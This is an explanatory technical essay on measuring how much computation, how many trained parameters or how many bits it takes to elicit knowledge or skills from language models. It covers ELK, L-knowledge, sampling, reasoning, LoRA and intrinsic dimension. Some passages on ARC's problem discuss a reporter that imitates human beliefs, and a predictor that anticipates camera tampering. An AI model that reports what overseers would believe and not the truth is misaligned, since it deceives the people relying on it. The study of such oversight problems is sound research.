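The main advantage of computation as a unit is that it puts training, searching and answering on one scale. It counts the search of Wen and colleagues, which uses no labels, and repeated sampling, which uses no gradient steps. It also handles two of the cases that made an unlimited budget absurd, because working out who wins a chess position with perfect play takes an enormous number of operations, and training a new network from scratch usually takes far more than a short fine-tuning run.

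A count of operations doesn't reflect what the training data contains. Training on 1.5 million tokens about newly invented facts takes 6.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, and so does training on 1.5 million tokens that only show the model what kind of answer is wanted, even though the first is a clear case of teaching. The count also usually leaves out the work of producing the data. For example, DeepSeek R1 generated the 29 reasoning traces that brought out so much skill in a smaller model, but the count for the smaller model doesn't include the computation behind R1.

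### Finding, applying and answering

"Compute" can refer to three different costs. Someone first has to *find* a procedure that works, perhaps by trying many prompts or learning rates. They then have to *apply* it, for instance by carrying out the chosen fine-tuning run. After that, each question takes some computation to *answer*. If finding costs F, applying costs A and each answer costs q, the total for n questions is

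$$C(n) = F + A + nq$$

The table compares three ways of getting ten-token answers from the 7-billion-parameter model. The costs are in operations.

| Procedure | Finding | Applying | Answering one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune once | 0 | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Fine-tune after 19 failed attempts | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Sample 1,000 answers per question | 0 | 0 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

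Sampling takes less computation than a single fine-tuning run for up to about 450 questions, or up to about 9,000 if the failed attempts also count. The elicitation cost of a kind of fact therefore depends on how many questions the reporter has to answer. Unlike someone with a single question, the vault's owner can spread the computation needed to find and apply a procedure over thousands of plans, because she asks the same question about each.

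Finding is the hardest of these costs to justify including. It depends heavily on luck and on what other people have published, so if it counts, a model could come to know a fact without any change to its parameters, as with better labelling tools. But without it, an experimenter could try a million reporters that answer at random, about one of which will get 20 yes-or-no questions right by chance, then report only that one and claim a very low elicitation cost.

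The usual protection is to select the procedure on one set of questions and test it on another. *Inside-Out* did this for its internal method, a *linear probe*, which uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state to predict whether a proposed answer is right. It trained a probe on every layer of the model, chose the best layer on about 200 questions, and measured knowledge on about 1,700 others. With this protection, a claim about what a model knows can reasonably leave out the cost of finding the procedure, but a claim about what an overseer can learn by a deadline has to include it.

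ARC's problem statement sets separate limits on the computation used for training and for answering. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising the reporter for its running time. They hope this would favour honesty, because an honest reporter can look up what the predictor has already computed, whereas a reporter that imitates people has to work out everything they would infer from the footage.

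The hope fails if that reasoning is easy in the training scenes. Imitating people then takes a constant amount of computation, however large the predictor becomes, while the honest reporter may have to consult more and more variables. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, almost any question might involve a great many of them. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether well-chosen training scenes could give the honest reporter a lasting advantage, since the honest reporter can reuse the predictor's inferences. If a cost-based definition sets a tight limit on the computation used to answer, it risks excluding facts about tampering while including predictions of what people will believe.

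Whether the reporter's total includes the predictor's own computation also matters. Christiano and colleagues consider a rule that counts all the computation behind whatever internal values the reporter reads. This rule favors answers that are available early. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which later rips. The honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the imitating reporter has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether people will notice.

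If the thief tampers with the camera first, the order is reversed. The predictor may first compute that nobody will notice anything, and only later compute whether the theft goes ahead. At that earlier point, the answer that takes the least computation is that the diamond will look safe.

### L-knowledge

*L-knowledge*, a definition that came out of the 2022 discussion of ARC's report, combines the length of a reporter with its running time. The motivating example is a book that describes a very fast way of sorting data. Someone who owns the book knows, in a practical sense, how to sort quickly because they can look up the method when they need it, but someone who owns only an encrypted copy doesn't.

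The definition considers programs that take a full record of the predictor's computation in some situation and output two bits. The first bit says whether the program can decide X in that situation. If it can, the second bit gives the value of X, and it has to be right in every situation where the program claims to be able to decide. The predictor has L-knowledge of X in a particular situation if some such program can decide X there and satisfies

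$$K + \log T < L$$

where K is the program's length and T its running time. With length in bits and logarithms to base 2, a 2,000-bit program that runs for a trillion operations has a score of about 2,040. Doubling its running time adds one.

The first bit lets the program opt out. Without it, if the predictor lost track of the diamond in a single scene, the definition would imply that it didn't know about the diamond in any scene. Requiring only that some short program give the right answer in the scene at hand would make the definition trivial, because either a program that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" would qualify.

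Even with the opt-out bit, a version of the trick still works, because a program can recognize one scene, give a memorized answer there, and opt out everywhere else. Picking out one scene from a million takes only about 20 bits plus some overhead, so a modest L makes every fact about every scene count as known. The proposal's defence is that overcounting doesn't harm safety, because it doesn't matter if a reporter tells the vault's owner more than the predictor knew. This defence is fair when the definition is used for oversight, but not when it is used to make claims about training.

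A simple fix is to require the program to decide a large share of the scenes. If tampering occurs in half of the scenes and follows no simple pattern, memorizing the answers to 900,000 scenes takes about 900,000 bits. A linear probe with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits. Any L comfortably between these numbers admits the probe and excludes the memorized list.

This also partly answers an objection about the choice of L. There are fewer than 2ᴸ programs shorter than L bits, so fewer than 2ᴸ variables can be L-known. Raising L admits more variables, but past some point everything counts as known. One critic doubted that, for programs of realistic size, any value of L would admit enough variables without admitting everything. In the example, a wide range of values would work. But none would work if an honest translation took a million bits, and translations of that complexity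 are the ones ARC worries about.

The logarithm is a more serious weakness because it gives running time far too little weight. Suppose the encrypted encyclopedia in a model's parameters has a 128-bit key. A program can include the key, which adds 128 to K, or try every possible key, which multiplies T by up to 2¹²⁸ and so adds up to 128 to log T. An L high enough to admit a 65,536-bit probe could easily admit both programs, even though no existing computer could finish the search. The definition then fails on a case much like the encrypted book. A separate limit on running time would exclude the search but not the program that contains the key.

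L-knowledge also requires the program to be correct on every input it claims to be able to decide. A translator that is right 95% of the time doesn't count, so the definition can miss knowledge that most people would recognize. Relaxing the requirement would mean choosing a target accuracy, which brings back δ.

The score applies to a translator that someone already has, so it leaves out the work of finding one. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ programs of 2,000 bits, and anyone who searched through them would also need a way to recognize the right one. A predictor can therefore have L-knowledge that nobody could ever extract.

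This gap led to an exchange about whether ARC's problem can be solved at all. The objection was that if the honest translation can be arbitrarily complex, no training method can be sure of finding it. One of ARC's authors replied that it could be arbitrarily complex without being arbitrarily complex *relative to the predictor*. If a reporter always had 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, for example, its complexity would grow without limit as predictors grew, but training the two together would not be much harder than training the predictor alone. The reply relies on ARC's use-based account of knowledge. If the predictor knows only what it uses to lower its loss, the reporter shouldn't need to be more complex than that part of the predictor, plus an amount that depends on how people model the world.

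A later response objected that this covers only what the predictor represents explicitly. A predictor might represent the position of the diamond and the boundaries of the vault, but leave the reporter to work out whether the diamond is inside. That calculation is trivial, and it would be pedantic to deny that the predictor knows the answer, but other questions might require calculations of any length. If the predictor represents only how a long line of dominoes is set up, a reporter that simulates their fall tells people something the predictor hadn't worked out. A limit on the computation for each answer can separate these cases, but a limit on the reporter's length can't, because the program that simulates the dominoes may be very short.

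The proposal also includes a conjecture, without proof, that if an AI system's plans depend on X, so that it would act differently if X were different, then the system has L-knowledge of X for some fairly low L. If the conjecture is true, L-knowledge would be valuable for safety, because an overseer who could extract all such knowledge would learn about any fact the system was exploiting.

### Sampling until the answer appears

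Repeated sampling moves the whole cost of elicitation into answering. If a model gives the right answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in k independent samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a single sample gives the correct answer with probability p, a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once takes about 3/p samples. That is 300 samples when p is one in a hundred and 3 million when p is one in a million. For a single question with a ten-token answer, drawing 3 million samples from the 7-billion-parameter model takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, nearly seven times as many as the fine-tuning run.

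*Inside-Out* found many facts for which sampling is this inefficient or worse. It tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, record labels and book authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer to the list if the model hadn't produced it. For 9% of questions, the correct answer never appeared in the samples, but the probe still scored it above every wrong answer. The figure was 7.2% when the count also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

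More samples would probably not have helped much. For the questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral-7B's 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found. Across the models, accuracy was 21.2% for the model's single most natural answer and 23.7% when the probe chose among the samples. It rose to 32.0% when the correct answer was added to the list the probe chose from.

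The probe seems to elicit these facts with little computation because the researchers supplied the answer, and judging one proposed answer takes about as much computation as generating it. Without the answer, someone who wants to know whom a person married has to propose candidates, and the paper notes that there are about 8.2 billion people. Checking them all at ten tokens each would take over 10²¹ operations, or about as many as 18,000 fine-tuning runs. A shorter list would take much less computation, but drawing one up requires information from another source. A longer list also makes it more likely that a wrong name will outscore the right one.

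So recognizing a fact can take much less computation than producing it, and whether the fact counts as known at a low threshold depends on the form of the question. This is reassuring for the vault, where the owner asks a yes-or-no question and there are only two candidate answers to check, but much less so for an open question such as "What is wrong with this plan?"

### Thinking before answering

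Models can also spend computation on an answer by writing out reasoning first. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps with simple factual questions, which don't seem to need reasoning. It took up to 100 samples per question, on two sets of 1,000 questions, from three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Switching reasoning on increased the share of questions with at least one correct sample for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on the harder set.

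One experiment separated the effect of computation from that of the reasoning's content by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler adds no information, but it gives the model more tokens to process before it answers. Single-sample accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler on the harder set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode.

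Filler tokens are a clear case for using computation as a unit, because they add no labels, hints or training, only more operations. On the harder set, results improved up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined, and they never matched the results from real reasoning. Much of the additional gain from reasoning came from related facts that the model recalled along the way. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash correctly named the tenth king of Nepal after listing the first nine.

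Gekhman and colleagues describe the extra answers as effectively unreachable without reasoning, but they compared the two modes at equal numbers of samples rather than equal computation. Generating 2,000 tokens of reasoning takes about as many operations as generating 200 ten-token answers, so a fairer comparison would give the model about 200 samples without reasoning for each sample with it. Even with equal computation, reasoning has the advantage of making a correct answer more likely on the first attempt, whereas someone with 200 different answers still has to work out which is right.

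For today's strongest models, the computation allowed per answer matters more than what they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could usually supply it without reasoning when given the passage that leads up to it. It counted the fact as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first show and which band first played at that venue.

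GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Reasoning reduced that share to 11% to 12%. Across the leading models, 10% to 20% of the facts were available only with reasoning. Whether these facts count as known depends on whether b allows a few tokens per answer or a few thousand.

The gains were largest for obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 percentage points for the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most popular. There is also evidence that the models were retrieving answers rather than deducing them. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, but only 5% to 20% of those that weren't encoded.

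The test for encoding again shows that a count of operations leaves out the information the person asking must supply. Reading a passage of about 100 words takes very little computation, so by this count almost every fact is easy to elicit. But the person asking has to supply the passage, and anyone with the Wikipedia article open can usually find the fact in the next few words.

### What a model can reach on a budget

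*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with finite resources for sampling, search and training. Fine-tuning counts as elicitation if it makes these behaviours more likely, and as capability creation if it enlarges the set. Li and Liu limit the resources because a language model gives nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so with unlimited sampling it could produce almost anything.

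Their main argument concerns *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If the pretrained model gives output y probability p₀(y), the reward is R(y) and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each output's original probability, so an output that starts at zero stays at zero. A rare output becomes more likely than a common one when its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of the common output's original probability divided by the rare one's. Suppose a correct solution has probability 1 in 10,000 and a common mistake has probability 1 in 2. The logarithm is then about 8.5, so with β at 0.1, the correct solution becomes more likely than the mistake if its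 reward is higher by just over 0.85.

A benchmark would show a dramatic improvement, although the model could already produce the solution. Before training, it took about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the solution, and afterwards it takes only a few. Li and Liu classify such gains as elicitation because a single round of training replaces the heavy computation previously needed for each answer. They make the same point about training on worked examples, and argue that the name of the training method doesn't determine whether a capability is new.

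They sort behaviours by how hard they are to reach. Those in *basins* appear under ordinary sampling, and those in *tails* appear only with many samples. Those behind *barriers* require the model to get through a series of unlikely steps first. A final group gets no probability from the model. They say that accessible support has no unique measure and depends on the model, the sampling method, the evaluation method and the amount of computation. Their position paper has no experiments and gives no value for the budget b, which someone has to choose before the distinction can settle a disputed case.

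What counts as a barrier also depends on which procedures are permitted. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. If it writes out whole solutions, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If a checker approves or rejects each step before the model goes on, the model needs about 40 single-step attempts. Li and Liu regard crossing a barrier as discovering something new, because it requires a change in how the model generates its attempts. Under the cost-based definition, the search that takes less computation sets the elicitation cost, so the model could count as having had the ability all along. But each of the checker's 40 or so verdicts gives the model up to one bit of information about the solution, and a count of operations leaves out this information.

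## Cost in added parameters

Limiting how many parameters training may change limits how much information it can put into a model. If changing a handful of parameters gives a model a broad skill, those parameters can't contain the whole skill, so most of it must have been in the model already. Vergara-Browne and colleagues list this among the three main arguments that fine-tuning is superficial, and point out that popular methods train less than 1% of a model's parameters. But 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 70 million parameters, which take up 140 megabytes at 16 bits each. That is enough to store many textbooks, so the argument only works when training changes far fewer parameters.

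### Adapters and random subsets

An *adapter* is a small set of new parameters that developers attach to a model while its original parameters stay fixed. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A with r columns and B with r rows, and replaces W with

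$$W' = W + AB$$

The *rank* r sets the size of the adapter. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, but at rank 1 the adapter's two thin matrices together have only 8,192. These entries add up over all the matrices in a model, and *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) puts the minimum for the language model Llama3-8B at 3 million parameters.

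To train even fewer parameters, an experimenter can use a random subset of the model's own. A random number generator picks, say, 100 of them before training starts. Each gradient step then updates only those 100 and leaves the rest at their pretrained values.

A related method trains d numbers that each move all the model's parameters at once, along a fixed random direction:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

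Here θ₀ is the D original parameters, z is the d trained numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix. Because z starts at zero, training starts from the original model. Storing P is unnecessary because the random number generator can recreate it from a *seed*, the number the generator starts from.

### Intrinsic dimension

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced this second method to find out how many parameters a problem needs. Its example has 1,000 parameters, of which the first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Each of these ten constraints removes one degree of freedom, so the solutions form a 990-dimensional set. The *intrinsic dimension* is the difference, 1,000 − 990 = 10. Training in a random subspace with ten or more dimensions will almost surely find a solution, and with fewer it will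 almost surely fail. Similarly, in ordinary three-dimensional space, a random line almost always crosses a given plane but almost never meets a given line. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) later based a general definition on the same difference.

Nobody can calculate the set of solutions for a real network, so Li and colleagues raised d until performance reached 90% of what ordinary training achieves. A target of 100% gave unstable results because tiny changes in accuracy changed the measured d a lot. They measured an intrinsic dimension of about 750 for a network with 199,210 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits.

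Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the measure to pretrained language models. To reach the 90% target, RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, needed 207 trained numbers for judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and 774 for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030. These are upper bounds, because a well-chosen subspace could need fewer trained numbers than a random one.

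The 90% target is more lenient than it sounds. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task, the target is 76.5%. Guessing gets 50%, so meeting the target takes only about three-quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

Some evidence suggests that the count reflects what a model has already learned. *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* reports that the chance of reaching a given loss in a random subspace jumps from 0 to 1 once the number of dimensions passes a threshold. That threshold is lower when the network starts from a lower loss, as a well-pretrained model usually does, and higher when the target loss is more demanding.

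### How few numbers are enough

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* uses a stricter scale, the share of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. It treats elicitation as fine-tuning under a limit on information, and seeks upper bounds on the number of parameters needed to reach a given performance. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, and model sizes and families. It also held for reasoning models and when models had more computation for each answer.

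A logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. If the curve runs over the logarithm of the count n, it has the form

$$r(n) = \frac{1}{1 + (n_{50}/n)^{k}}$$

where n₅₀ is the count that recovers half the gap and k sets the steepness. Suppose 100 parameters recover 50% and 10,000 recover 95%. Then k is about 0.64, and recovering 99% takes about 130,000. Nothing in such a curve marks a point where elicitation ends and teaching begins. With b at 100 parameters, the model has the skill if δ is half the gap and lacks it if δ is 95%.

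Morris and colleagues went down to a single trained number with a method they call TinyLoRA. It starts from a standard decomposition of each weight matrix, which finds the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. The method keeps the strongest two and trains a short list of numbers v₁ to vᵤ that recombine them. The change it adds to W is

$$\Delta W = U S\,(v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u)\,V^{\top}$$

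U, S and V come from the decomposition and the P's are fixed random matrices, so training changes only the v's. Many weight matrices can share the same v's, and if they all do, a single number can adjust the whole model.

Training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on unseen school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. The model was trained with reinforcement learning on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K. It wrote four solutions to each problem and earned a reward for each correct final answer.

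The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because the paper also gives a score of 88.2% for the untrained model, from another team's evaluation. The 13 numbers add less than four points to that score. Harder problems leave more room for improvement, and the table shows results after training on harder mathematics. The average covers six tests, including the two shown, and the first and last rows come from the other team.

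| Trained parameters | Average of six tests | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | 64.6% | 3.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 74.6% | 16.0% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 78.2% | 20.0% |

On average, 13 added parameters recovered about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and 196 recovered 87%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. If so, the 13 parameters work partly by making the model use more computation on each answer, which a parameter count doesn't measure.

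Another model in the same experiments supports the idea that many of the added parameters are needed for style. After full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Math averaged 59.5%, more than the Instruct model, so it had at least as much mathematics to bring out. Yet training 196 parameters recovered only 29% of its improvement from full fine-tuning, probably because, unlike the Instruct model, it hadn't already learned how to respond to a question. A parameter count therefore measures how far a model is from *showing* a skill in the required form, and a model that knows more can be further away.

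Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, Qwen's low count of trained parameters may partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark, which is also prior knowledge but not the kind the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The training method changes the count even more. When Morris and colleagues trained the model to imitate worked solutions, it reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. They explain that worked solutions contain a lot of incidental wording, and imitation doesn't separate the details that matter from the rest, so the few trained parameters are used to fit all of them. A reward carries at most one bit, but that bit indicates whether the answer was right. With b at 13 parameters and δ at 90%,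 the model can do school mathematics if the permitted procedures include reinforcement learning, but not if they include only imitation.

### What a parameter can hold

The amount of information a parameter can hold depends on its precision. A single real number with unlimited precision can hold any dataset. For example, a million yes-or-no answers can be written as ones and zeros after the point of a binary fraction, such as 0.1011… Doubling the number moves the first answer in front of the point. Dropping that digit and doubling again gives the second answer, and so on. If a definition counted parameters without limiting their precision, a reporter with one parameter could answer anything, whatever the predictor knew.

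Computers usually store a parameter in 16 or 32 bits, so it can hold at most that much information. In practice it holds much less, and the amount depends on the circumstances. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to memorize a random table, and it stored 2.88 bits per parameter.

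Donoway and colleagues report that an adapter performs worse than full fine-tuning once it has to absorb more than a certain number of bits per trained parameter. The limit is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits in elicitation and 1 bit or more in teaching. An adapter with 10,000 parameters would start to fall behind at 100 to 1,000 bits in elicitation and at 10,000 or more in teaching. They leave the reason open. *Bits That Count* uses such limits to predict when adapters will do worse than full fine-tuning. The limits are awkward for the definition because they mean that a parameter's usable capacity depends on whether the model already had the skill, which the parameter count was supposed to establish.

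The ceiling is still useful for a capacity check. A hundred parameters at 16 bits hold 1,600 bits, enough to memorize 1,600 yes-or-no answers, so the elicited answers have to go well beyond that before anyone can conclude that the model supplied them. Partial memorization also needs ruling out. Suppose the right answers to m questions are coin flips that the model has no way of knowing. An adapter of B bits has at most 2ᴮ settings, and even if someone picks the best one with the answers in hand, its average score is no higher than

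$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{B \ln 2}{2m}}$$

An adapter that holds 1,600 bits can reach at most about 74% accuracy by memorizing answers to 10,000 balanced yes-or-no questions, and about 57% on 100,000. If an adapter of this size scores 95% on 10,000 questions, it must be using information from outside the adapter.

Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. On a test of 1,000 problems, a rise from 76% to 91% means 150 more right answers. Even if every answer were a whole number from 1 to 100, a list of 150 would take about 1,000 bits, nearly five times what the adapter can hold. From the other baseline of 88.2%, a rise to 91.8% means only 36 more right answers, which would take about 240 bits, slightly more than the adapter can hold. The adapter had no access to the test answers in training, so it could not have memorized them, but the argument that it is too small to store them is much weaker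 with the higher baseline.

Some well-known results used enough parameters to store every training label. For the paraphrase task, Aghajanyan and colleagues had about 3,700 training examples and 207 parameters, which hold 6,624 bits at 32 bits each. The result still counts as evidence because they scored the model on other examples. For the question task, they used 774 parameters, which hold about 24,800 bits, far too few to store the labels of its 363,000 examples.

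The check doesn't work for an isolated fact. Picking out one person's spouse from 8.2 billion people takes 33 bits, which fit into three parameters. If an adapter with three or more parameters makes a model name the right spouse, the name could have come from the adapter. Parameters are therefore a sensible unit only for broad skills and for whole classes of facts, where the model is tested on facts from the class that were left out of training.

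### Positions, seeds and data

The positions of the trained parameters can carry information too. There are about 2²⁷⁴⁶ ways to choose 100 positions out of 7 billion, so a deliberate choice could carry up to 2,746 bits, more than the 1,600 bits in the parameters' values. A random choice carries no information about the task unless the experimenter tries several and picks among them. Reporting the best of 1,000 seeds can add as much as 10 bits. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each size and kept the best, which adds fewer than 3 bits.

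At the other extreme, all the information can be in the positions of the changed parameters. *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) cites two earlier experiments that reached high accuracy in image recognition by learning which weights of a random network to remove. The remaining weights kept their random values, so counting only the parameters with new nonzero values would give a cost of zero.

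The count also omits the training data. In the 13-parameter run on GSM8K, the model went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, so it received 90,000 rewards, or up to 90,000 bits, to set the adapter's 208 bits. The adapter can have kept no more than 208 bits of that data, so the argument about where the skill lies still holds. But the data matters to an overseer, because if finding only 13 numbers takes thousands of scenes that nobody can label, the vault's owner can't get the answer.

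### Networks that were never pretrained

A more serious objection is that training a few parameters can also produce skill in a network that has learned nothing. The digit recognizer of Li and colleagues started from random parameters, so it knew nothing about digits before training. Yet it passes the capacity check, because its 750 trained numbers hold 24,000 bits at 32 bits each, while the labels of the 60,000 training images take about 199,000 bits to store. Passing the check shows only that the adapter doesn't contain a list of answers. It may still contain a rule for producing them, if a short rule is enough to recognize digits given the network's structure.

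Frankle and colleagues found the same thing in 2020 with larger image networks. They trained only the normalization layers, which multiply each internal feature by one number and add another, and froze every other weight at its random starting value. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 110-layer network reached 69.5% accuracy with about 8,300 trained parameters. Training all 1.7 million parameters gave 93.3%, while random guessing would give 10%. An 866-layer network reached 82% with about 65,000 trained parameters.

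Training nearly switched off between a quarter and a half of the features, so it worked partly by picking useful features from a large random supply. The location of the trained parameters mattered a lot. When Frankle and colleagues trained the same number of parameters at random places in the network, accuracy reached only 56%.

Zhong and Andreas studied transformers, which are closer to language models. They kept the inner layers random and trained only the *embeddings*, the tables that turn input symbols into lists of numbers and the final list back into symbols. These networks scored 100% on adding ten-digit numbers, on addition that wraps around at 199, on finding a marked item in a long list, and on checking whether parentheses balance. The last task uses four symbols and the network's internal lists have 1,024 entries, so the two tables contain 2 × 4 × 1,024 = 8,192 trained parameters.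 Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network could already perform these tasks and needed only the right encoding of inputs and outputs. If b were 10,000 parameters, an untrained network would count as knowing how to check whether parentheses balance.

The objection is weaker for knowledge of facts. A random network can happen to contain a way of adding numbers, because addition is a short procedure, but it has no information about who married whom. Zhong and Andreas's random transformer memorized 4.5% of the entries in the random table, compared with 80.5% for the fully trained one, and stored only 0.41 bits per trained parameter. If training a few hundred parameters makes a model correctly answer thousands of unrelated factual questions that were not in the training data, pretraining is the only plausible source of the answers.

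For skills, the inference depends on how many trained parameters the same architecture needs without pretraining. The random networks needed about 750 to recognize digits and thousands or more for the other tasks, whereas Morris and colleagues needed 13 for word problems in English. Aghajanyan and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six language tasks every 10,000 updates. The number of parameters needed fell steadily during pretraining, although the model was not pretrained on the tasks. At some early checkpoints they could not measure this number, even when searching up to 4 million parameters.

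A low parameter count is good evidence of prior knowledge only when a randomly initialized copy of the model needs far more parameters to reach the same accuracy. A random transformer can balance parentheses with 8,192 parameters, so if a pretrained model needs 5,000, that is very weak evidence that it already knew how. Needing only 13 for word problems is much better evidence, because nobody would expect a random copy to make any real progress with so few.

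## Cost in bits, as a common unit

Labels, trained parameters and prompts all give a model information, so we can measure all three in bits. If text carries one bit per token, LIMA's 750,000 tokens of training data hold 750,000 bits. The smallest ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama3-8B has 3 million parameters, which take up 48 million bits. The adapter adds less than 0.1% to the model's parameters, yet it can hold 64 times as much information as LIMA's training set.

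A more important advantage of bits is that the length of a message depends on what its receiver already expects. If a model gives a word probability p, an efficient code needs log₂(1/p) bits for that word. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 99% after "The capital of France is" needs about 0.014 bits for it. The same model might give the capital of a country that someone invented yesterday a probability of one in a billion, and that name would take about 30 bits. A count of labels would count each capital as one label. Measured in bits, a training text is shorter the more likely the model already was to produce it.

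### The length of the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn this idea into a definition of cost. In their terms, a task T consists of a set of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring answers. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score of a program P is its average over the inputs. The *task complexity* of T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

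$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\,\}$$

A second quantity lets the program read a model's weights θ while it runs:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

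Suppose the task is to name the spouses of 10,000 people without a mistake, and each name takes 33 bits. Without a model, the shortest program is little more than a list of the names, which takes 330,000 bits. If a program of 5,000 bits can get all the names out of a model, that model contains 325,000 bits of information about the task. If these people never appeared in the model's training data, the program still has to include the list, so the model contains about zero bits of information about the task.

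In this notation, a model is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task if C(T_δ | θ) is at most b. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks of practical interest have high complexity on their own, but a pretrained model is adaptable to them with small b and high δ.

The condition that the task is complex on its own is necessary. A program can always ignore the weights, so access to a model never makes a task more complex. A few lines of code can multiply whole numbers, so with b at 10,000 bits every model is adaptable to multiplication, even one with random weights.

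Task complexity extends *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. That measure applies to one fixed string, which the program must reproduce exactly. A task can have any number of inputs, and reaching 90% accuracy may take far less information than reaching 100%.

### Data, adapters and prompts as programs

To measure lengths in practice, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write each program as a Python script together with the data or parameters it loads. Existing software libraries don't count towards the length.

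For a prompt, the program stores a version compressed by *arithmetic coding*, which it can decode using the model. This method gives every possible text its own slice of the numbers between 0 and 1, as wide as the probability the model assigns to the text. Any number inside the slice identifies the text. A wider slice contains a number with fewer binary digits, so a text with probability P takes about log₂(1/P) bits. The program decodes the prompt and puts it in front of each test question. Some prompts contain only worked examples, and others add an explanation of the task.

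For training data, the program contains compressed examples and repeats the fine-tuning from the beginning. It uses the model to decode one batch, takes a gradient step on that batch, and goes on to the next. It then uses the fine-tuned model to answer the test questions. The program must contain the training questions as well as their answers, because it may use only its own contents, the model and the test input.

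For an adapter, the program stores the trained parameters, normally at 16 bits each. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how large the adapter should be and how precisely to store its numbers. In both cases, the program doesn't include the training data, so an adapter trained on 395,000 examples takes as many bits as one of the same size trained on a hundred.

Sixteen bits per parameter may be more than needed. *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much adapters memorize and found only a couple of bits per trainable parameter. A better encoding of adapters might therefore make these programs several times shorter.

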